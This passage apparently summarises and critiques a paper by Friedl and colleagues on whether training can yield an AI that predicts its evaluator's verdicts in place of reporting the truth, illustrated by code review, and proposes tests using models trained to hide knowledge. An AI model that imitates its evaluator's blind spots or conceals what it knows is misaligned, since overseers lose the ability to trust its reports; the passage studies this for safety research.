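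Their example is a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer marking its judgements. If every mark in training is right, one system may learn to report whether code is correct while another learns to predict what the engineer would say. Both give the same answers throughout training, so the feedback can't favour either. When they are later given code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest system reports the fault and the other says the code is correct.

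Friedl and colleagues conclude that training may produce a system that imitates the evaluator if the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong elsewhere. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that earns the highest reward will reproduce those mistakes.

The title is stronger than the first of these results, which is only that training *may* produce a dishonest system, with no estimate of how likely this is. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that training doesn't favour any of the equally successful systems over the others. Real training methods may favour some solutions, for example simpler ones, and reporting whether code works might be simpler than modelling an engineer's blind spots. Developers would still need evidence that training had favoured honesty, and they couldn't get it from questions that the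 evaluator marks correctly, because the honest and dishonest systems answer those alike.

The theorem is about training and best guesses, so it doesn't directly cover stated probabilities or tests of a finished model. But its reasoning applies to any test in which an honest model and a dishonest one would behave identically. To tell them apart, a tester needs cases where they would behave differently, or evidence from inside the model.

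Friedl and colleagues suggest testing elicitation methods on models that researchers have deliberately given hidden knowledge. A tester could confirm that a model recognises a disease, then train it to understate that disease in both its reports and its choices. The tester could then compare the trained model's token probabilities and internal activity with the original model's to see whether either still reveals the hidden knowledge.
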